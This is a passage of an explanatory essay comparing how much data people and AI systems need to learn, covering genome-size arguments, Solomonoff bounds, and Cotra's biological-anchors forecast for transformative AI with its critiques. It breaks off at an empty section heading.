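Comparisons on a new task have a further problem, because adults already know a great deal when they start. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps in a game where the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers changed how the game looked or how its controls worked, but kept the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

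| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Background as above, and every platform looks different | 7.6 minutes |
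| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. With all the visual cues hidden, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and they moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the players who quit were the slowest, the 20-minute average is too low.

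Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program only on a smaller game. It needed about four million actions, whether or not the game was disguised. People needed about 3,000 actions in the normal version and 6,500 in the disguised one, so the disguise cut their advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people as much in the small game as in the large one, they would still be about 100 times faster than the program, though they would still know that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

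The program's four million actions are now mainly of historical interest. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans ahead, outscored the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, with no earlier experience. It still did very badly where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on *Private Eye*, against roughly 70,000 for people. The game in the experiment also had only a single reward, at the end, but a player who recognises a key and a door can guess the goal without ever receiving a reward.

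The experiment doesn't show where the players' knowledge came from. People must learn that keys open doors, but a tendency to investigate anything that stands out from its background could be partly innate.

### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive with 20 or 30 hours of practice, while companies train self-driving cars on far more data. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly seven million hours, or over 200,000 times a learner's 30 hours.

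But the learner is about 17 years old and has spent nearly 90,000 waking hours watching objects move, judging distances, guessing what people will do, and riding in cars. With those hours included, Waymo's total is only about 80 times the learner's. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software, which gives a ratio of nearly 4,000. Patel also estimates a gap of three to four orders of magnitude after counting childhood.

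Neither calculation measures how much data a machine needs. Companies don't train on every mile their cars drive, and the cars keep adding miles after they have learned to drive. The total also leaves out simulated driving, which Waymo uses on a large scale. The finished network must fit into a computer in the car, so it may need more training data than a larger network would. Most of a teenager's 90,000 hours also had little to do with roads.

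Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours with a company's whole dataset is unfair, but he thinks a fairer test would also favour people. That test would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program would then be able to drive, because a company that had one would use it instead of collecting billions of miles. This is plausible, though a company might also not use such a program because it was too expensive to train or too large to run in a car.

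Language models allow a similar test, since pretraining is something like a childhood. Patel says that the models still need hundreds of experts to write examples for each professional skill, and that they may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would do it once or twice. Yet a pretrained model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. Unlike a teenager who has learned to drive, though, it loses what it learned when the text is gone, unless its developers train it further.

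## Whether inherited knowledge explains why people need less data

One explanation for the gap between people and language models is that natural selection did much of the training in advance. A child who has heard 100 million words was not starting from nothing, so comparing the child with a network that starts from random parameters is unfair. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the usual objection, which is that frontier models fill terabytes and the genome is far too small to hold anything similar. (Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took up a whole byte.)

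The objection has been proved correct for a learner with unlimited computation, but it fails for learners with limited computation, which include every brain and computer.

### The limit for an ideal learner

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define an ideal way of predicting, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Its performance limits how much any inheritance can help:

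1. Write the whole inheritance as a program of K bits. For any sequence of observations x, the program gives a probability P(x). This covers inherited learning methods as well as inherited facts, because P(x) reflects everything the learner would pick up along the way.
2. The ideal learner inherits nothing. It runs every possible program at once and gives each program of K bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ.
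3. Its own probability M(x) is the weighted sum over all programs, so it is at least as large as the contribution of any one of them: M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ P(x).
4. Prediction loss is the number of bits by which the outcome surprised the learner. Someone who gave the next word a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits. Taking logarithms in step 3 gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K

The inheritance saves at most K bits in total, plus a constant that depends on the programming language, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the inequality in step 3 to show that the complexity of a world without randomness roughly limits the ideal learner's mistakes in that world. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls an earlier bound by Solomonoff the main justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

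The functional genome's 63 megabytes are about 500 million bits. If all of them helped to predict text, and they were spread over the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's training text, they would supply an ideal learner with about 0.00003 of the roughly four bits in each token. If the learner used them as early as possible, they would run out after about 100 million words, since that much text also contains about 63 megabytes of information. For an ideal learner, the genome could therefore replace as many words as a child hears by age 13, but not 100,000 times as many.

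The limit applies to total loss, not to the number of words, so a tiny advantage could last for trillions of words. It also holds only for a learner that gives every program some weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates why this matters with ravens. Someone who starts out thinking that every percentage of black ravens is equally likely gives each exact percentage, including 100 percent, a probability of zero, and still gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero after seeing a million black ravens. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that all ravens are black is about 99 percent sure after seeing 100 black ravens.

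### How a short rule can replace a lot of data

A convolutional network has a built-in rule that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. Suppose a cat can appear in 10,000 positions, 50 labelled pictures are enough to learn what cats look like in one position, and the rule takes 200 bits to write down.

- A network with separate connections for each position has to learn each one separately, which takes 500,000 pictures.
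- A network with the rule built in uses the same connections everywhere and needs only 50 pictures. If each detector looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the network has 25 connection strengths to learn instead of 250,000.
- The ideal learner already considers the rule, as one short program among many. Not having it built in costs at most 200 bits. Each wrong answer costs at least one bit, so this means no more than about 200 extra mistakes.

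The same 200 bits therefore save the ideal learner a couple of hundred mistakes, but they save the first network nearly half a million pictures. The first network could represent the right answer, but gradient descent has no step that merges 10,000 detectors when they are all learning the same thing.

Real savings are smaller, because neighbouring positions overlap and ordinary networks share some of what they learn. Developers can also make up for a missing rule with computation, by having a program shift each of the 50 pictures into all 10,000 positions to produce 500,000 training pictures. The rule matters less with enough real data. Google's Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, has much less of this assumption built in. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both trained on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million.

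For some problems, a small hint provably saves an enormous amount of data. One example is a panel of 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of certain switches are on. Someone sees random settings, and whether the lamp lights for each, and has to work out which switches count. Each observation gives one equation, so slightly more than 100 observations are usually enough for someone who writes them all down and solves the equations. That takes about 10,000 bits of memory, the square of the number of switches. The computer scientist Ran Raz proved in 2018 that with memory well below this square, the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of switches.

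A 100-bit note could list the switches that count. It would save the first observer about 100 observations, in line with the limit for ideal learners, but it would save an observer with a poor memory exponentially many observations.

A learner that approximates the ideal one doesn't automatically share its guarantee either. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), an approximation can be arbitrarily accurate on average and still make errors whose total grows exponentially with the complexity of the world it is in. This can happen when the approximation is wrong only after sequences to which the ideal learner assigns very low probability. Those errors hardly affect the average, but a particular world may produce those sequences. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that actual neural networks fail this way, but a network's good predictions alone don't establish that the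 K-bit limit applies to it.

### Information and computation

Kolmogorov's measure ignores the time a program takes to run. AlphaZero's training program and the rules of chess are both short, so by this measure the trained network contains hardly any more information than they do. Yet receiving the finished network saves the thousands of hours on specialised chips needed to regenerate it from the program and rules.

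*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner can extract from a dataset with a fixed amount of computation. Among the programs that can predict the dataset within that limit, the paper selects the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the bits of data it fails to predict. The length of that program is called epiplexity, and the bits it fails to predict measure what still looks random to the learner.

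They tested the measure on rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules, and eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random to them. They kept improving on rule 54 and learned a lot of structure, such as patterns that travel along the row and collide.

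In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks could write out the intermediate rows. With little computation, these networks did worse than those that gave the answer directly. Past a certain amount, they suddenly did better, probably because they had found the short rule and could apply it step by step. The length of the best program then fell sharply. A learner without enough computation to run a short rule has to store many of the rule's consequences instead, so a trained network can be much larger than the information someone would need to supply to replace it.

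The physicist Charles Bennett's 1988 notion of logical depth describes what a learner gains by inheriting such consequences. An object's depth is roughly the number of steps its shortest programs take to produce it. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them immediately. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program just contains the list. A table of the best moves in Go is deep, because a short program could compute it from the rules but would need an enormous number of steps.

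If the genome contains hard-to-find information about how to build a learner, its size is a poor measure of how much work it saves. Natural selection may have taken millions of generations to find a wiring rule that fits into a few hundred bits, and a child could not rediscover that rule in twenty years. But nobody has measured how hard the brain's wiring rules are to find, and some may be easy.

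The time saved can grow exponentially with the length of a hint. In a blind search through all programs of a given length, each bit known in advance halves the number left to try, so 40 bits cut the search by a factor of about a trillion. According to Finzi and colleagues, Achille and Soatto argued in 2025 that past data helps a learner with a new task by reducing the time needed to solve it. The greatest possible speed-up depends on how much information the past data and the new task share.

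Useful priors can even come from data that contain nothing about the world. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns from randomly chosen cellular automata, which are rules like those above but on a two-dimensional grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from random parameters. Training on the patterns first helped more than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. The patterns contain no words or facts, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to infer a hidden rule from examples. Still, a 1.6-fold speed-up is far smaller than a 100,000-fold one.

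### What pretraining corresponds to

A small amount of inherited information can therefore replace a lot of data, but only if it encodes general rules, because facts and detailed memories don't compress nearly as well. This matters to the debate over whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood.

| | Evolution | Pretraining of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
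| Starting point | Simple organisms | Random parameters | A brain with regions and connections in place |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Error on each token | Experience, rewards and teaching |
| Data | The lives of a vast number of animals | 15 trillion tokens | About 100 million words by age 13, plus the senses |
| What it leaves behind | At most 63 MB of functional DNA | 140 GB of parameters | About 125 MB of memories over a lifetime (Landauer) |

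Zador suggests, half seriously, that AI researchers could rename supervised learning, which trains networks on labelled examples, "supervised evolution". He reasons that artificial networks must extract from data both what animals learn and what their ancestors acquired through selection. Selection acted on quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, which suggests how much searching may have gone into the rules a child inherits. The small size of the genome still limits how much information those rules can contain.

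Selection also favours animals that need little learning. Zador compares a species born with 98 percent of its adult ability to one born with 50 percent that needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Grimmer models this pressure with meta-learning, an AI method in which an outer loop adjusts a network's starting parameters and an inner loop briefly trains the network on a task. Grimmer uses a version that scores the network after each training step instead of only at the end, much as a young animal has to survive every day of its childhood. The outer loop can then favour built-in skills or fast learning, whichever works better, without the researcher choosing in advance.

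In the essay *The real data wall is billions of years of evolution*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight doubts that AI developers can copy whatever lets people learn from far less text. Others have suggested such copying in response to the worry that AI progress will slow when developers run out of text. Dynomight accepts that people have a learning algorithm, but argues that it may not be possible to copy if it consists of millions of interacting "hacks" tuned to the environment. This is consistent with the formal limit, because a million hacks of 100 bits each would fit into 12.5 megabytes.

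One reader thought the algorithm probably takes few bits to store but enormous amounts of data and computation to find. In reply, dynomight largely agreed but was less confident, since evolution may not have selected very hard for intelligence and the human strategy may not be that complicated. In that case, evolution's long history would make the search look much harder than it is.

Karpathy's best evidence for inherited training is the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. In his interview with Patel, he said that evolution must have some way of encoding a neural network's weights in DNA. When Patel objected that the weights would not fit, Karpathy agreed that there must be "miraculous compression". The zebra shows that a genome can replace much of the practice needed for running, so genome size doesn't rule out inherited skill in general. But zebras and their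 ancestors have had to run for millions of years, so their example doesn't show that a genome could do the same for algebra.

The zebra example also shows where the comparison with pretraining fails. According to Patel's figures, Llama 3's parameters store only 0.07 bits per token of training text but take up about 2,000 times as much space as the functional genome. Much of that space goes to facts, which evolution can't pass on in any quantity. Karpathy suspects that these facts hold the models back, and he would like to remove them and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. Such a core would be much closer to what a genome provides, but nobody yet knows how to separate it from the rest.

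Amodei's intermediate position avoids some of these problems. He told Patel that humans adapt at several levels: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reactions. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between the first two. He placed learning from text in the model's input, which doesn't change the parameters, between long-term and short-term human learning. He called the difference in sample efficiency a real puzzle but guessed that it may not matter in practice.

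This describes the stages of training well, but it doesn't explain the quantity of data. Even if pretraining has to supply everything that people inherit, an ideal learner would catch up after only 500 million extra bits of prediction loss, so something else must explain the trillions of tokens. Either gradient descent is a very inefficient way to find what evolution found, or most of the tokens teach the models things that no single person knows. Both are probably true to some extent.

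Patel rejects the comparison, but he thinks evolution found the brain's hyperparameters (settings such as its size and speed of learning) and its loss functions (which define what counts as an error). In his view, the brain then trains its parameters during life. His argument from genome size is strong against the claim that the genome contains the equivalent of a pretrained model's knowledge, but weak against Zador, because settings and loss functions are short rules of the kind that can save a limited learner a lot of data.

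Patel's second objection is that if pretraining makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills as quickly as a person does, instead of needing examples from hundreds of experts for each one. This objection does not depend on the size of the genome.

Amodei answers that developers don't intend to teach every skill separately. The first GPT model trained mostly on fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks grows. He adds that trained models already learn well from long inputs. For example, a model can continue a list of house sizes and prices it has never seen.

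If he is right, each generation of models should need fewer examples than the last. If they don't, pretraining has failed to reproduce whatever makes people quick to learn new skills. Evolution could still matter in that case, because people may have inherited a better way of learning that pretraining doesn't find.

### Skills too new to have evolved

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested a way to separate inherited knowledge from inherited learning ability. According to saanyaojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he thinks evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but not why they learn mathematics, programming or driving so quickly and reliably. These skills are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. He concludes that current models generalise much worse than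 people, for reasons nobody fully understands.

A commenter on dynomight's essay makes the same point, arguing that sea sponges were not running crude computer programs a billion years ago. The commenter concludes that whatever people inherit must be very general, and estimates its size at between a few bits and several megabytes.

This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit facts about mathematics, but it is less effective against the idea that they inherit abilities they can reuse for it, such as a sense of quantity, spatial reasoning and language. A rule that evolved for one purpose can work for another, just as convolution helps with medical scans although nobody designed it for them. People are also not especially quick to learn mathematics, which takes most of them more than ten years of school.

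Sutskever's argument leaves open whether the general ability is inherited. It must be at least partly inherited, because chimpanzees don't learn algebra however well people teach them. But the inherited difference between the two species fits in at most a few megabytes, and much of its effect on the mind may come from producing a larger brain. For an ideal learner, a few megabytes would be worth several million words of text. If the inherited difference accounts for most of the human advantage, it must do so by changing how the brain learns or how much it can compute.

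In a set of lecture slides, Zador offers another explanation, that animals learn about as well as people but people get better priors from culture. A short genome doesn't limit these priors, but they reach a child as speech, books and lessons, so they are already part of the child's data. Culture can explain why 100 million words teach a child so much only if those words are better chosen than a model's training text. This is plausible for school lessons but less so for ordinary conversation.

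### Brain size, planning and training choices

The gap may have several causes that have little to do with inherited knowledge. One is size, since larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. He uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to estimate how much the difference could explain:

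L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. In a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. With the study's value of 0.28 for β, the data could shrink by a factor of 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10.

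A factor of 10 would explain only a small part of a 100,000-fold gap. But the formula describes models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained in the usual way, and extending it to infinite size is a guess. It also can't show how a very large network would behave if trained differently.

Planning may explain more. A learner that can predict the results of its actions can practise in imagination, which uses computation in place of experience. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. Language models mostly learn from actual attempts at a task, so they may benefit greatly from imagined practice. Like the shifted pictures of cats, imagined practice creates no new information about its subject,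 but it can still help a learner that could not work out all the consequences of its existing information at once.

Training choices also affect how much data a model needs. Because text has been cheap, developers have usually added more of it instead of getting models to learn more from each page. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. The order of the data can help too. Finzi and colleagues trained two networks on the same chess games. One saw the moves and then the final position, while the other saw the final position first and had to work out the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, and the network that learned it was later much better at judging which player had the advantage.

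*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* reviews several other explanations and finds none satisfactory. Children can choose what to learn, which in theory could account for the whole gap, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Giving models a body has not helped either. Language models have improved robots, but training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks. A special design for the human brain is also doubtful, since it looks like an enlarged primate brain, and researchers have found no biological learning rule that outperforms the standard method for training networks.

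More images or video would probably not close the gap. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the information in a set of small computer-generated images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact value of each pixel. The same amount of text contained far more structure for a network to learn.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains learn from little data because they are enormous relative to what they store. Such a network would memorise poorly and perform badly for most of its training, then settle on solutions that generalise well. This would fit the fact that people forget most of what they read but seldom make the strange mistakes that models do. The proposal is speculative, but developers could test it by training a model with several trillion parameters on a small, varied dataset for relatively few steps, with unusually large parameter changes at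 each step.

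## Evolution's total computation as a forecast for AI

Some forecasters set aside the question of what people inherit and ask how much computation it took to produce a human mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this approach to estimate when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked in three steps:

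1. Choose a biological quantity and estimate how many FLOP of training it implies, using the algorithms of 2020.
2. Do this for six quantities and weight the answers by how plausible they seem.
3. Project computer prices, spending and algorithms forward to find when developers could afford a training run of that size.

The result was a median date in the early 2050s.

### The anchors and their arithmetic

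The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that people reach their most productive age at about 32, after a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The first factor is very uncertain. Estimates range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹, according to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

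Cotra expected transformative AI to need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and babies may be born with priors that a machine would have to learn. She therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold. She also raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP because she reasoned that if the smallest amounts were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI.

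The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, which Cotra put at 750 million. The model still does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times as much as a brain, so it uses each parameter more than ten million times a second. Cotra assumed that it must learn what evolution selected for, such as the ability to learn quickly, and that one training example of this lasts about five years of the model's experience. Her median then works out as

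10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds × 1.7 × 10⁹ examples ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

or about two examples per parameter. Using the functional genome instead of the whole genome would reduce the number of parameters twelvefold and the total about sevenfold, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. The mouse genome is about as large as the human one, so by the same reasoning, it should have cost only about $2 million to train a model that learns new games as well as a mouse-sized brain might, but nobody had such a model in 2020.

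The evolution anchor covers all animal nervous systems since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here. The other two figures describe nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the average ancestor. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10²⁰ to 10²², so this uncertainty alone could make the total ten times larger or smaller. Large brains add less to the total than their size suggests. The 7 billion people in her calculation perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes, and the human population was far smaller for nearly all of its history.

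The other three anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, with the usual ratio of parameters to computation. They differ in the "horizon". *Grokking bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, defines this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A system predicting the next word of a text gets feedback at once, but one writing a business plan may not get any for years.

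| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

### Checking the evolution anchor against energy

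Erdil looked for a physical limit on the evolution anchor by treating the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Erdil then roughly adjusted the estimate downward because a FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, living things use far more than the minimum energy, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. He arrived at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

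Ahuja and Schmidt used the computational efficiency of the human body instead of Landauer's principle. They reasoned that a joule of food yields more computation in a human body than the average joule of sunlight has yielded on Earth, so the human rate should give an upper bound. That bound was about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the food a person eats and 6 × 10⁴⁰ based on the energy the brain uses, both a little below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were far lower, at 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷.

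The bounds don't follow from this description alone. If a body runs on 100 watts and its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each joule supports 10¹³ FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times the bound from food energy. The calculation must therefore include large further reductions or assume a much slower brain.

A simpler check counts only the energy that photosynthesis captures, roughly 10¹⁴ watts. At the human body's efficiency, this could support 10²⁷ FLOP per second, and the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate would need about 1 percent of that. Her total is therefore physically possible, but the energy limit doesn't rule out a true figure many times higher.

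### Why the total serves as a ceiling

Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would take more computation than evolution did. She thought 25 percent would also be defensible, but not 50. She argued that natural selection wastes a great deal of computation because population size depends on how many animals the environment can feed, not on how many are needed to find useful traits, and because luck often decides which animals survive. Developers can use smaller populations and tests in which luck matters less.

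She also pointed to the achievements of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which the animals in her calculation would have performed in a hundredth of a second. If machine training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on AI timelines. The upper limit holds only if AI needs no more search than evolution did.

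One reason for doubt is that the 10⁴¹ FLOP cover the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating both, and the estimates of the extra computation that Ahuja and Schmidt collected differ enormously. Running the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model of the atmosphere 4 × 10²⁹, both negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, even at an unrealistically low one FLOP per atom per second. *Minecraft* is surely too simple, since one copy could not hold 10²¹ worms, but nobody has worked out how much detail would be enough.

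This is a serious problem for a literal rerun of evolution. It matters less for AI development, because companies train models on existing text and software and can let those models act in the real world.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if evolution produced a technological species on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰, every such species would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because no such species exists where it failed. The 10⁴¹ FLOP would then be the computation for one extremely lucky run, and developers who simply repeated it would need 10²⁰ runs on average.

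Other intelligent animals offer some evidence against such extreme luck. Octopuses and crows can solve complicated problems, and their lineages split from ours when our common ancestors had much simpler brains. People were bound to find intelligence in their own lineage but not in these others, so finding it there suggests that moderate intelligence evolves fairly readily. It remains unclear how unlikely the last step to human abilities was.

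The timing of human evolution may also be a clue. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. People appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life, although biology and the physics of stars have no obvious connection. Carter considered how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers:

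- If it needs much less time than the Sun's life, people should have appeared much earlier.
- If it needs about the same time, two unrelated processes happen to match, which would be a coincidence.
- If it needs much longer, most planets never produce observers. The few that do must succeed before their star dies, and will usually do so fairly late.

Carter chose the last option and suggested that evolution had to pass through one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the last step comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, so an arrival halfway through fits one hard step. More recent models suggest the Earth will remain habitable for only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which means people arrived 70 to 80 percent of the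 way through. That fits three or four steps better.

The most commonly proposed candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. They are also spaced fairly evenly, about 0.8 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts.

Mills and colleagues offer a different explanation for the late arrival of humans. The early Earth may have been unfit for people and for some of the steps that led to them, such as complex cells and animals. Each step could happen only after the environment had changed enough, which took geological time. A trait that seems to have evolved only once also need not be improbable. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and other traits may look unique only because every other lineage that had them died out. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable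 alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, much of evolution's duration reflects how slowly the planet changed, so it overstates how difficult the search was.

Even if the hard steps are real, most of them don't affect the evolution anchor. AI developers don't have to reinvent cells or photosynthesis, and Cotra started counting only with the first neurons. Of the five candidates, only *Homo sapiens* clearly falls within the period she covered. Erdil argued that the abilities relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, whereas evenly spaced steps would put the last hard one about 300 million years ago. If so, no correction is needed. But that spacing is only an average, so one hard step could still have come later. Carter counted the final development of the human brain as a hard step, and all the lists Mills and colleagues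 surveyed include the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

Erdil also estimated that the largest correction that might be needed is a factor of up to a million, which would raise the anchor to 10⁴⁷. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. The correction is much smaller than 10²⁰ because one long search is more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. With six hard steps, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of time, so a search about 2,000 times as long would offset odds of one in 10²⁰. With three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long.

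If the step from ape to human intelligence was a rare accident, evolution's total computation is therefore a less reliable upper limit than Cotra's 10 percent suggests. If it wasn't, the limit is probably far too high, because developers may not need to repeat all the evolution since the first neurons. A population of 10,000 with human brains, living for the roughly 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, would perform about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, about 50 million times less than the total for all animals. The actual population was probably larger, but its early members had smaller brains.

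### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that biological totals are almost useless for predicting when engineers will build AGI, because engineered systems use resources differently. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his case, progress depends on new methods that nobody can foresee, so a forecaster cannot calculate what the methods of 2020 would achieve with more computation. Running ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, on a faster computer would not have produced GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the method to a Victorian scientist predicting when spaceships will arrive by calculating when ocean liners will be as large as the Moon.

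Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own biological comparison. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online extract from Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, he thought Moravec's old forecasts failed because they ignored the computation needed for training. He thought the right anchor for training lay somewhere between evolution, which finds things by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its data. On Cotra's figures, that range is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide to forecast a date.

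Shulman replied that new methods depend on computation, because researchers tend to find the best algorithms for a given amount of it fairly soon after it becomes available. A forecast based on computation would therefore capture much of the effect of new ideas. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, accepted that a more efficient method than deep learning might be necessary but thought the breakthroughs could take well over 30 years. Unforeseen methods can thus make a forecast too early or too late.

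Alexander returned to the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right that more computation would keep producing better AI in a measurable way, and that no new method has yet overturned this. Removing every anchor except the neural network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change her forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. (The article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is Erdil's figure, not Cotra's.)

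*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this defence. The essay argues that what individual nematodes compute is irrelevant to how humans evolved, and that if a method produces such an anchor, its other anchors are doubtful too. Averaging removes random errors, but it doesn't help when the estimates are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The essay also says that a new method did arrive around 2024, when developers began to let models do far more computation before answering. One commenter doubts that this changed the long-run trend, because the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people.

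The nematode objection is a strong reason not to treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as a likely requirement, because living nematodes are not our ancestors and most of the computation in their nervous systems went into staying alive, not into a search for better brains. It is a weaker reason not to use the figure as a ceiling, since counting irrelevant computation only raises the total. But the total could still be too low if it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, or if evolution depended on a rare piece of luck.

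### The record up to late 2026

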